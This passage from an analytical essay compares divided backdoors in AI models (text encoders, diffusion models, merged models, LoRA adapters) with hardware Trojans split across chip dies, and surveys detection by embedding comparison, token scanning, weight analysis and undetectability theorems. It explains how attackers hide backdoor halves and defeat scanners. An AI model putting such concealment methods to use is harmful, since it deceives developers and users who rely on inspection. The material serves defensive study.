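A trigger can also consist of several words that must all appear in one prompt, such as the phrase that SMOKE responds to. This divides the trigger but not the backdoor, even if none of the words has an effect by itself, because all of them reach the same altered model together. The chip equivalent is the Trojan that activates on T1 and T2 when both signals are on one die, where replacing that die removes the Trojan.

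The number of words in a trigger doesn't depend on how many parts the attacker altered. SMOKE uses a trigger of several words and one altered model, while LoRango uses no trigger words and two altered adapters.

The table shows how the definition applies to each case. Percentages are attack success rates, except for TrojanMerge, where they are the share of answers that were harmful. The figures for Jiang and colleagues measure similarity to the attacker's cartoon, where 1 is an exact copy.

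| Case | Altered parts | What else it needs | One or more parts clean or absent | All altered parts together | Divided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | 1 encoder | Trigger | – | Works with a clean diffusion model | No |
| *When LoRA Betrays* | 1 adapter | Trigger | – | 99.8% | No |
| BadMerging | 1 model | Trigger | – | Over 90% after merging | No |
| Merge Hijacking | 1 model | Trigger | – | 92–100% after merging | No |
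| SMOKE | 1 model | Merging, trigger | – | 86–96% | No |
| Poison-then-Hide | 1 encoder | Fine-tuning, trigger | – | Up to 97% | No |
| BadBone | 1 model | Learned visual prompt, trigger | – | 98.66% in one test | No |
| Stable Diffusion 3, one object | 1 encoder | Trigger | – | 100% | No |
| Stable Diffusion 3, whole picture | 3 encoders | Trigger | 70% with T5-XXL clean | 98% | No, the effect builds up gradually |
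| TrojanMerge | 2 models | Merging | 23–26% for the altered models alone | 72–85% | Borderline |
| MergeBackdoor | 2 or more models | Merging, trigger | Chance level for each model alone | Near 100% | Yes, if also dormant when merged with clean models |
| Jiang and colleagues | Encoder and diffusion model | Trigger | 0.10–0.12 with a clean encoder | 0.94–0.95 | Yes, though the other pairing has no score |
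| LoRango | 2 adapters | Nothing | 2.8–4.6% alone, 0.5% mismatched | 98–99% | Yes, with a slight leak |

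## Whether inspecting each part alone can find a divided backdoor

The argument that component inspection cannot find a divided backdoor rests on the attacker's result appearing only when both altered parts are present. An inspector who examines one part, alone or with a clean partner, would therefore have nothing to find. Jiang and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they write that, if a developer combines one altered part with a clean one, "there is no risk of backdoor exposure".

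The argument fails only at its last step. Testing a part alone will not produce the attacker's result, but an altered part can still differ from a clean one in what it passes on, in its weights, or in less obvious features of the final picture. In the two-signal Trojan, die B corrupts nothing when a tester runs it alone, but it still produces the signal T2, which a clean die would not.

### Why the embedding has to change

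When two parts work in sequence, such a difference provably exists. Let A be the clean text encoder, A* the altered one, and A(p) the clean embedding of a prompt p. Let B* be the altered diffusion model, and B*(e, n) the picture it generates from an embedding e and starting noise n.

Suppose the altered encoder gave the same embedding as the clean one for every prompt. Then

B*(A*(p), n) = B*(A(p), n)

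for every prompt and every starting noise. Replacing the altered encoder with the clean one would change no picture at all, so the backdoor would work equally well with either. But a divided backdoor has to stop working when someone makes that replacement. The two encoders must therefore give different embeddings for at least one prompt.

The same reasoning shows how often they must differ. Pictures can change only for prompts whose embeddings change, so the share of triggered prompts with a different embedding is at least

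r(A*, B*) − r(A, B*)

where r is the attack success rate. In Jiang's Van Gogh test, the rate was about 94% with both parts altered and at most 9% with a clean encoder. The altered encoder must have changed the embedding for roughly 85% of triggered prompts or more.

The proof assumes that the embedding is the only thing the encoder passes to the diffusion model. This is safe for two neural networks in an ordinary image generator, but not for two stacked dies, which can also affect each other through heat. The proof also sets no minimum size for the difference. Compressing an encoder without adding a backdoor slightly changes its embeddings for every prompt, so an inspector has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

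A similar proof applies to the diffusion model. If B* drew the same picture as the clean model B from every embedding, replacing B with B* would change nothing, so the two must differ on some embedding. However, a clean encoder may never produce that embedding, so someone who tests B* by typing prompts into a generator with a clean encoder could try every possible prompt without activating B*. To find this half of the backdoor, the inspector would have to bypass the encoder and supply embeddings directly, and an embedding in Stable Diffusion consists of tens of thousands of numbers.

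### The cost of finding the right input

Knowing that some input would reveal a backdoor doesn't help much if nobody can find that input. Suppose a chip Trojan waits for one particular 32-bit value. Random testing would take about 4.3 billion (2^32) tries on average to hit it, or about 50 days at 1,000 tests a second.

Suppose the attacker divides the 32-bit trigger between two dies, each checking 16 bits. Random tests satisfy one half once in 65,536 (2^16) tries on average, which takes about 66 seconds. If the inspector can see that half fire, dividing the trigger makes the backdoor much easier to find.

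Whether an inspector can detect the backdoor depends on the test. Die B sends its signal, T2, to die A, so an inspector can observe it by measuring the contact between them. T1 stays inside die A, which never fails while T2 is held at 0. But if the inspector also sends random values through the contact, T2 is 1 in half the tests, and an error appears about once in 131,072 tries.

| Test | Average number of random tries |
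|---|---|
| Both dies joined, only the final output visible | 4.3 billion |
| Die B alone, T2 visible | 65,536 |
| Die A alone, T2 set at random | 131,072 |
| Die A alone, T2 held at 0 | Never succeeds |

These numbers apply if the attacker split the condition evenly and T2 is a single wire. If die B responded only to a long message from die A, or if one die checked all 32 bits, the saving would shrink or disappear. The Stable Diffusion backdoor resembles the uneven case, because the encoder alone recognises the trigger and the diffusion model only responds. Finding the trigger in the encoder is therefore about as hard as in an ordinary backdoored encoder, but the inspector has to examine embeddings rather than wait for the attacker's picture.

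Prompts are also harder to search than 16-bit numbers. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, an inspector can easily try each one, but there are 2.5 billion two-token phrases and 125 trillion three-token phrases.

### Merged models and a secret in two shares

The proof about embeddings doesn't apply to model merging. An encoder and a diffusion model stay separate, so an inspector can measure what passes between them, but models that are merged pass nothing to each other. Two altered models could in principle answer every possible input exactly as clean ones would and still produce a backdoored model when someone merges them. Their weights would have to differ from those of clean models, but the weights of any two honestly trained models also differ.

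Cryptographers have a simple example of how little one part can reveal. Suppose the secret is a single bit, s. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose another bit, r, then gives r to one person and r ⊕ s to another, where ⊕ again means "flip if the other value is 1".

| Secret | Coin | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

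The secret is 0 if the two shares match and 1 if they differ. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. A person with only one share therefore learns nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computing power, so the argument against component inspection is fully correct in this case.

A divided backdoor reaches this limit only if each altered model is exactly as likely to come from honest training as from the attacker. No published model backdoor seems to come with a proof of this. MergeBackdoor's altered models evaded the detectors it tried before merging, but a better detector might succeed. Unlike a random bit, a model's weights must also make the model work, and changes that serve the backdoor may interfere with that. In TrojanMerge, for example, the altered models gave many more harmful answers than the originals in two of three cases.

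### Three kinds of inspection

An inspector can examine a part's final output, the embeddings passed between the parts, or the weights. The table shows what each might reveal about the backdoor divided between an encoder and a diffusion model.

| What the inspector examines | What it requires | Altered encoder | Altered diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pictures | A clean partner | Perhaps a spoiled picture, if a test prompt contains the trigger | Probably nothing, if every embedding comes from a clean encoder |
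| Embeddings | A reference copy | A different embedding for triggered prompts, and perhaps for related ones | A different response to unusual embeddings, if the inspector supplies them |
| Weights | A reference copy and, ideally, several harmless modified versions | Possible traces of the trigger | Possible traces of the response to the unusual embedding |

Testing the final output is simplest, but a random test will rarely come near the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the researchers had a backdoored language model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the hidden behaviour, which involved Harry Potter, and using that text as a prompt would not have activated the behaviour. The researchers' scoring method ranked the text second, but the first- and third-ranked texts were irrelevant numbers and arithmetic.

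A more systematic approach is trigger inversion, which starts from a suspicious output and works backwards to an input that causes it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguably the most successful method in the competitive rounds of TrojAI, an IARPA programme on backdoors in AI models. The method takes a lot of computing. Half of a divided backdoor never produces the attacker's output on its own, so an inspector has no obvious output to work backwards from. An inspector with a reference encoder could instead search for prompts whose embeddings differ most between the supplied encoder and the reference, but nobody seems to have tried this on a divided backdoor.

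Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner that doesn't need to be given the trigger. The scanner tries to make a language model reproduce fragments of the attacker's training data, then ranks possible triggers by their effects on the model's outputs and attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones.

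Those 41 models all had backdoors with a fixed output. A dormant half would not produce that output, so the scanner would lose one of its main clues, although the attention patterns might remain. The method also works only on models that can generate text. This rules out the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but generally not the language models that newer image generators use as encoders.

### Distorted meanings without the trigger

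Comparing embeddings would be much easier if an altered encoder also behaved oddly without the trigger, and Chen and Zhu (2026) found in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* that this can happen. They used the method of Struppek and colleagues to alter Stable Diffusion's text encoder so that a trigger would make pictures black and white. When they asked for black-and-white photographs in ordinary words, without the trigger, some of the pictures came out in colour.

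To measure the damage, Chen and Zhu compared the altered encoder's embeddings with those of a clean copy:

drift = 1 − cos(clean embedding, altered embedding)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so identical embeddings have a drift of 0. The researchers used 120 prompts related to the attacker's intended style, such as "grayscale photo", and 120 matching prompts with neutral words, such as "photo". Average drift for the related prompts was 9.43 times as high as for the neutral ones when the target style was black and white, 3.17 times as high when it was blurry, and only 1.50 times as high for an encoder altered to produce dogs.

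Chen and Zhu explain this as a side effect of training the backdoor into the encoder. The training moves triggered prompts towards the target meaning and is meant to leave ordinary prompts in place, but it also distorts the embeddings of nearby meanings. Changing only a single token's embedding caused little distortion.

Standard quality tests can miss the problem because they average over thousands of unrelated prompts. In the earlier study of this backdoor, the average score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell only from about 0.30 to 0.28. In Chen and Zhu's test, the score for some black-and-white prompts fell by 0.10, or about a third.

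The evidence for objects is weak. For the dog backdoor, pictures from related prompts did not match their prompts significantly worse than pictures from unrelated prompts did (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu point to larger losses among the worst 5% and 10% of related prompts. But the gaps are small, and among the worst 1%, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

An inspector could therefore detect some altered encoders without knowing the trigger, by comparing their embeddings of many styles and subjects with those of a reference copy. This would be harder in practice than in the experiment, because Chen and Zhu already knew which styles to test. Their harmless comparison was also a clean encoder retrained on general captions. Retraining an encoder to understand anime prompts would probably change the embeddings of those prompts too, and a high drift score would not show whether the change was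 harmless.

It is also uncertain whether a divided backdoor would cause this distortion. The backdoors that Chen and Zhu studied target an ordinary meaning, with many ordinary prompts close to it. Jiang's encoder instead produces an embedding that a clean encoder would not, and few ordinary prompts may be close enough to it to be affected. Chen and Zhu did not test a divided backdoor or an altered diffusion model.

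### Scanning every token

*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), designed for image-generator adapters, comes closest to a practical inspection of both kinds of component. It puts every token in the text encoder's vocabulary into four simple sentences, such as "a photo of" followed by the token. If the adapter changes the text encoder, the scanner measures how far each embedding moves from the original. If the adapter changes the diffusion model, the scanner measures how strongly the changed weights respond to each token.

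A backdoor should make a few tokens stand out. The scanner compares a file's score with those of 200 harmless adapters and flags the file if it scores higher than about 90% of them. The scanner doesn't generate any pictures, so a scan takes less than four seconds once the models are in memory.

Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular public ones that they treated as harmless. The scanner flagged 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and 10.95% of the public ones. Its highest-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 89.4% of cases, and at least one of its top five did in 99.4%. Many tokens similar to the trigger in meaning or spelling also activated the backdoor. A learned trigger is therefore easier to search for than an exact 32-bit number, because finding a similar token may be enough.

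The false alarms would be a serious problem on a large website. If 1 in 1,000 shared adapters had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about 97 of the 100 backdoored adapters in a collection of 100,000, along with about 10,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. A tester can check an alarm by generating pictures with the suspicious tokens the scanner lists, but this might reveal nothing if the adapter contains only half of a divided backdoor.

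None of the seven groups of backdoors in the test was divided. In two groups, the adapter changed both the text encoder and the diffusion model, but the scanner had both sets of changes in the same file. The scanner flagged all 240 adapters that changed only the text encoder, which is more encouraging. The embedding proof shows that a divided backdoor's encoder also changes the embeddings of triggered prompts, so a scan of the encoder has a reasonable chance of finding a one-token trigger.

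The altered diffusion model would probably be harder to find, because the scanner tests it with embeddings from the clean encoder, and none of these may resemble the unusual embedding that activates the backdoor.

### Traces in the weights

Every backdoor that depends on altered weights changes the weight file, but so does harmless training. Finding the backdoor therefore depends on whether an inspector can tell the two kinds of change apart.

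*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 common backdoors in image classifiers against 17 defences. Many of the backdoors were designed to be inconspicuous in the input image or in the model's internal representation of it. Defences that examine the weights could still weaken or remove them, because a few neurons were unusually important to the backdoor. The researchers then built an attack that leaves weaker traces in the weights, and it resisted the defences. A clean weight scan is therefore stronger evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker didn't expect the scan.

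Weight scans have done very well on adapters for language models. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a clean separation between backdoored and harmless adapters in three model designs. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of the size of the weight changes perfectly separated the backdoored test adapters from the harmless ones. A detector that ran the model with test prompts, however, worked only if some of the prompts were close to the unknown trigger.

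Inspecting a model's weights can recover part of a backdoor's trigger as well as detect the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this for language models without running them. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, then calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

Used directly, these scores are nearly useless because harmless training affects many of the same tokens. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean models made from the same original, their scores had a correlation of 0.78. The solution was to standardise every token's score against several clean models:

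z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

A token with a high z has changed much more than it normally does. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, the token with the highest z was part of the trigger. Five clean models are enough for the comparison, and they do not have to have been trained on the same task as the suspect model.

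The method failed against an attacker who knew what it measured and could suppress that signal during training. Khilar did not recover the trigger from any of eight models trained this way, although the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger remained the top candidate in some individual places in the network, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms a longer list would cause on clean models.

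All these models had at most 500 million parameters. Khilar cites another weight scanner whose accuracy score fell from 100% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on one with 7 billion (guessing would score 50%). Reese and colleagues similarly found in TrojAI that weight analysis worked best on small models with a set of reference models, and much worse on large, complex ones. The 24-billion-parameter encoder in FLUX.2 is far larger than any model Khilar tested.

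The published weight scans also concern backdoors that need only one altered model. They might work on half of a divided backdoor, because an encoder that has learned to recognise a trigger has to store that ability somewhere in its weights. They seem less promising for LoRango, because a list of suspicious tokens could not include a trigger that isn't a token.

A suspicious trace doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce "natural Trojans", such as an association between cows and grass so strong that the background affects the model's answer. An attacker could exploit this kind of weakness without having planted it.

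### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

These methods might improve, but inspection has mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In both, an attacker with a secret key can change the model's answer to any input by slightly altering that input.

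The first theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The theorem shows that an attacker can add a backdoor so that nobody without the key can find, in reasonable computing time, even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers.

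The embedding proof guarantees that some prompt reveals a difference between the altered encoder and the reference copy, but it provides no way to find that prompt. If an attacker could build an encoder's half of the backdoor in a way similar to the construction by Goldwasser's group, testing the two encoders side by side would not find it. The theorem doesn't rule out noticing that the weights differ, and Goldwasser's group did not try to hide the added mechanism from someone who examines them.

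The other theorem covers an inspector who can see all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the backdoored model from a clean one would then require solving a problem that mathematicians believe is extremely hard, such as certain ones about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

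This guarantee is stronger but covers a much narrower class of models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The text encoder and diffusion model of an image generator have many layers, and training adjusts weights throughout them. The theorem also concerns comparing the suspect model with clean models in general. An inspector who has the exact original file can compare it with the suspect directly and see any change.

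*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to deeper networks and proved that some backdoors would remain hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. The result requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input into fewer numbers, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range.

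Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the statistical distance between backdoored and clean models is at most

√(m/n)

If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, this is 0.01. If we ignore the omitted factors, an inspector shown a model that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored could correctly tell which it is at most 50.5% of the time.

In this theorem, the attacker's key makes it possible to find two different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. That could be dangerous in a face-recognition system, but it differs from a triggered picture because the theorem doesn't show how to make an encoder produce one unusual embedding on command. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention a recent result that extends undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, under a computational hardness assumption. None of these theorems concerns a backdoor divided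 between two components.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoning, the more usual way of installing a backdoor, cannot give an attacker this kind of protection. A poisoned model learns the trigger from labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. If the training procedure can learn the trigger from 1,000 such examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises it. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

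The result doesn't contradict the 2022 theorems, because the attackers in those theorems put information into the model by routes other than labelled data. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which might come from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident. These would be especially hard to collect for half of a divided backdoor, since that half causes no incidents until someone joins it to the other.

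A defender's chance of success also depends on what the model can compute. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If both sides have unlimited computing power, defending against the backdoor is as hard as learning the function. With realistic limits on computing, defence is easier than learning for some classes of functions, but impossible for classes that contain obfuscated programs, which work normally but have logic that nobody can read in practice.

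An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it or seeing the weights. Its methods depend on regularities in the correct answers, which let the defender check or rebuild one answer from the answers to other inputs. The prompt "a red fox beside a fallen tree" has no single correct picture, so it is unclear how these guarantees could apply to image generators.

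## Where the comparison with chips fails for learned weights

The backdoor in Stable Diffusion works much like the two-signal Trojan, but a chip is a physical object that a factory makes from a drawing, while a model is a file of numbers. This difference affects how an inspector can examine the parts, how the parts connect, and what can happen to them after purchase.

### Something to check the part against

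The layout that a design company sends to a foundry shows where every transistor and wire should go. If the finished chip has a gate that is not in the layout, an inspector knows something is wrong without working out what the gate does. No document specifies what a model's weights should be. A developer who trains a text encoder doesn't choose its weights one by one, and a second training run with different random numbers would produce different weights that work about as well.

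Chip designers can often also write down exactly what a circuit should do. An adder should give the sum of its inputs, and software can sometimes prove that a design does so for every possible input. A North Dakota State University news release (NDSU, 2026) describes mathematical checks of this kind on 28 designs for a type of clockless chip, including large encryption circuits. The checks found every Trojan the researchers had planted, all of which responded only to abnormal inputs, which existing checks did not cover. The researchers tested only three kinds of Trojan, all of their own design, so the result may not carry over to other kinds. Still, nobody could write such an exact requirement for an image generator, because a prompt has no single correct picture.

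Comparing a die with its layout is a strong defence against a dishonest foundry, but a much weaker one against a dishonest supplier of finished dies. A vendor who hides half a Trojan in its own die also puts that half in the layout, so the two match. The buyer may also never see the layout. Chips therefore lose much of this advantage when a Trojan is divided between suppliers.

People who download a model can often use the public model it was copied or customised from as a reference, in place of a chip's layout. An inspector can subtract one set of weights from the other. If the download is supposed to be an unaltered copy, every difference should be 0, and a computer can check this for billions of weights. Few chip buyers have such a good test. If the model was customised, though, the inspector still has to determine whether the differences come only from harmless training or include half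 of a backdoor.

In both fields, comparison with a reference copy can reveal only changes made after the copy was created. It would therefore miss a backdoor in the public base model, just as it would a Trojan in the original chip layout.

### Reading a chip and reading a file

An inspector needs an image of a chip to compare it with its layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this comparison works on four real chips, made with processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One team made ten small changes per chip, and the other had to find them.

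The changes affected standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. Some replaced an empty filler cell with a working cell, and others replaced one working cell with another. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so they altered the layouts, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The genuine chips then looked tampered with to the team doing the search.

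That team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope. The 65-nanometre chip alone required 4,225 images. Software then aligned the images with the layout and compared the two cell by cell.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Changes found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
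| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It also raised 517 false alarms, a tiny share of the cells, but on the 28-nanometre chip false alarms outnumbered real finds by about 50 to 1. Dust and debris obscured some cells. The researchers hoped to find the three missed changes with cleaner images and better software.

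Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same images in 2026 and found that this hope was only partly justified. Their method compares the positions of the vias in each cell, and it missed none of the original changes. But they also compared the cell types with each other, using a similarity score:

similarity = vias that match / all vias in the two cells

If two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 of them match, the score is 0.75. In the 28-nanometre process, five pairs of cells with different functions scored 1. Most of the closest pairs did opposite things. For example, a buffer passes on its input unchanged and an inverter flips it, yet in some sizes the two look the same from the back.

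In a 28-nanometre design for a small processor, the researchers made the processor treat every program as fully privileged by swapping just two cells. They did not manufacture this chip, and its Trojan would be permanently on, so a program that tried to use forbidden memory would expose it. A Trojan with a trigger would need many more swaps. More expensive imaging might tell the cells apart, and designers can avoid the ambiguous pairs.

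Imaging also destroys the chip, so the inspector has to test a sample and trust the rest. If a foundry had altered 1% of a batch, an inspector who imaged 20 randomly chosen chips would have only an 18% chance of picking an altered one.

Anyone who has a weight file can copy it exactly, without the dust, blurred images or damage to the original that can complicate inspecting a chip, and can run as many tests on the copies as they like. But the file is hard to understand, because a weight of 0.0132 has no meaning by itself, whereas an engineer who identifies an inverter on a chip knows what it does.

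The imaging team didn't need to understand the chips, because it only matched pictures to a layout. An inspector with the right reference copy can likewise find every changed weight without interpreting any of them. Being able to interpret the part matters when there is no reference, or when the supplier had an honest reason to change the file. A chip engineer can then at least begin with gates whose functions are known. An inspector of weights needs methods like Khilar's, which recovered trigger words from small language models but not from models whose attacker had prepared for the method. Weights can be copied exactly, which helps the defender, but the difficulty of interpreting them probably helps the attacker more.

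### A place on the chip, or a change everywhere

A hardware Trojan's extra gates take up space on the chip. The imaging team found all the added cells and missed only replacements, which fits its conclusion that Trojans that are easier to insert are also easier to find. Designers can also try to leave little in the layout that an attacker could use. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to secure layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three specialists who inserted Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had at least some weaknesses.

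A model has no empty space for its developer to fill, and further training can change every weight slightly. An inspector may therefore find millions of differences without being able to locate the backdoor.

These differences can still have a simple structure. A LoRA adapter, the usual kind, changes a table of weights by the product of two much smaller tables:

ΔW = B × A

For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, B could be a single column of 1,000 numbers and A a single row of 1,000. Their product changes all million weights, but those 2,000 numbers determine the whole change. Many harmless adapters have the same structure, so finding it doesn't prove there is a backdoor, but it lets a scanner examine 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

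Chen and Zhu found a similar pattern in the embeddings of an altered text encoder. For groups of related prompts, they calculated how the difference between the altered and clean embeddings varied from one prompt to the next. They then measured how much of that variation lay in its two main directions:

share = (s₁² + s₂²) / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s measures the variation in one direction, from largest to smallest. If the values were 6, 3, 2 and 1, the two main directions would account for (6² + 3²)/(6² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 45/50, or 90%. The share was higher for prompts close in meaning to the attacker's target than for unrelated ones. A backdoor may therefore involve many weights but push the embeddings in only a few directions. This could also be a clue to half of a divided backdoor, but that is untested.

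The contrast between chips and weights also has exceptions on both sides. The cell swaps that Dorschel's group describe add no gates, and some attacks on models edit only a small part of the weights. The attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) alters only the layers where the diffusion model takes in the embedding. An inspector checking a diffusion model for half of a divided backdoor could reasonably look at those layers first. But an attacker who knew this could spread the change more widely, with far more freedom than someone who has to fit gates onto a crowded chip.

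### Power, delay and heat

Testers can detect a Trojan in a chip without triggering it, because its gates affect the chip's power use, timing and temperature. *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, by Jain, Zhou and Guin, reviews methods that measure these effects. Most of these methods need a golden chip or simulation data to show how a clean chip would behave.

*Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain* describes a version that builds the sensors into the chip. The sensors are ring oscillators, loops of gates that switch back and forth at a speed that depends on local conditions. In a 28-nanometre process, they correctly separated all clean devices from infected ones without activating the Trojan. The sensors might also detect half of a divided Trojan, because it too consists of real gates. However, the researchers tested only one benchmark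 Trojan, and a half smaller than that Trojan might be indistinguishable from the normal variation between chips.

One method in the survey by Jain's group needs no clean chip at all. It looks for extra flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit:

1. The inspector runs the chip normally and uses a laser to map every flip-flop that is switching.
2. The inspector puts the chip into test mode, in which the designer's flip-flops form a chain, and sends alternating 1s and 0s through it.
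3. The inspector compares the two maps. A flip-flop that appears on the first but not the second was not part of the designer's chain and may belong to a Trojan.

An attacker can't add the Trojan's flip-flops to the chain, because the chip would fail its manufacturing test. The method works on Trojans that count events or store earlier inputs. It would not find a simple gate that reacts when T1 and T2 are both 1, since that gate stores nothing.

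Altered weights leave no comparable traces. For a given embedding and number of steps, an ordinary diffusion model performs the same multiplications whether its weights are clean or altered. An inspector can therefore learn practically nothing from running time and memory use.

An inspector can instead measure the model's internal calculations, which are arguably better evidence than a chip's power use. With the same software and settings, the embedding of a prompt can be identical every time, whereas power measurements of a chip always vary slightly. The test on simulated chip stacks showed how much trouble noise can cause. But an idle gate may affect a power measurement during any task, while the encoder's embedding might look suspicious only for prompts that contain the trigger, so the inspector may have to find such a prompt first.

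The lack of physical effects also leaves the attacker without a hidden route such as heat. The two parts can communicate only through the embedding, so an inspector knows exactly where to look for the connection.

### Wires and embeddings

A wire between two dies has a fixed position and a documented purpose. If die B sends T2 through a particular contact, die A receives a 0 or a 1 there, regardless of who designed the two circuits. The numbers in an embedding have no such independent meaning, so the encoder and diffusion model must learn through training to use them in the same way.

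Suppose W is the table of weights with which a diffusion model takes in an embedding e. Someone could rotate every embedding by the same amount, R, and adjust the diffusion model to undo the rotation:

(W R⁻¹)(R e) = W e

The rotated pair would generate the same images as before. But if someone replaced the rotated encoder with the original one, the diffusion model would compute W R⁻¹ e and probably generate nonsense, even though neither file is faulty.

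A divided backdoor has the same limitation. The altered diffusion model can respond to the unusual embedding only if it uses the same embedding space as the encoder that produced it. A supplier who alters a CLIP encoder therefore can't expect it to activate a backdoor in a diffusion model built for Qwen embeddings, and the two parts wouldn't work together even without a backdoor. If a developer trains a new diffusion model for an encoder from another family, or puts a small translator between them, the original connection may not survive. This gives the buyer some protection that a standard connection between dies would not.

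In practice, the protection is weak because many developers use the same few public models. An attacker who starts from a popular base already has the shared embedding space. All nine pairs that Jiang and colleagues tested came from the Stable Diffusion family, and nobody has shown that a divided backdoor can work across unrelated families.

Blocking the connection is also harder in a model. Someone who assembles chiplets can leave out an unnecessary wire, or put a monitor between two chiplets to stop forbidden requests. In a model, the unusual embedding travels through the same numbers as the user's prompt, so a developer can't block those numbers without disabling the image generator. A filter would have to tell the attacker's signal apart from all legitimate prompts, including strange ones.

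### What changes after purchase

Nobody can edit the transistors of a finished chip. Dorschel's group points out that a Trojan in silicon may stay effective for the whole life of the device, and that a software update may not fix it. The owner of a bonded stack can't easily replace one die either, whereas someone who distrusts an AI model's text encoder can delete it and download another.

Owners also change model weights for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a generator a new style or making it fit on a smaller computer. Either change could damage a backdoor by accident, but recent tests suggest that buyers shouldn't rely on this.

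The image generators in *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) had backdoors that made one object appear in place of another. Fine-tuning weakened these backdoors gradually, and training a LoRA adapter weakened them less than retraining all the weights. After five other attacks had modified a backdoored model one after another, the original backdoor still succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 98.8% when it was the only one.

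The backdoor in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* was even more persistent, with a success rate above 90% throughout fine-tuning on clean pictures. In *BadVideo* (2025), the success rate of a backdoor in a text-to-video generator stayed above 80% for up to 100 passes through the clean training data. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) reports that the older backdoor by Struppek and colleagues, which alters the text encoder, held up comparatively well during 500 steps of further training, although detectors caught 92% of its triggered samples on average.

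Results for language models vary far more. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues inserted several backdoors into Llama 2 and then fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews. They compared this fine-tuning with their own defence, which merges the suspect model with a clean one and adds neutral definitions of important words to the prompt. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Backdoor | Before | After fine-tuning | After Lethe |
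|---|---|---|---|
| CBA, several trigger words in different parts of the prompt | 100% | 100% | 6.6% |
| BadEdit, direct edits to a small part of the weights | 100% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| ROME, direct edits | 100% | 5.2% | 0% |
| MEMIT, direct edits | 100% | 0% | 1.3% |
| LWP, changes to the early layers | 73.8% | 3.4% | 4.9% |

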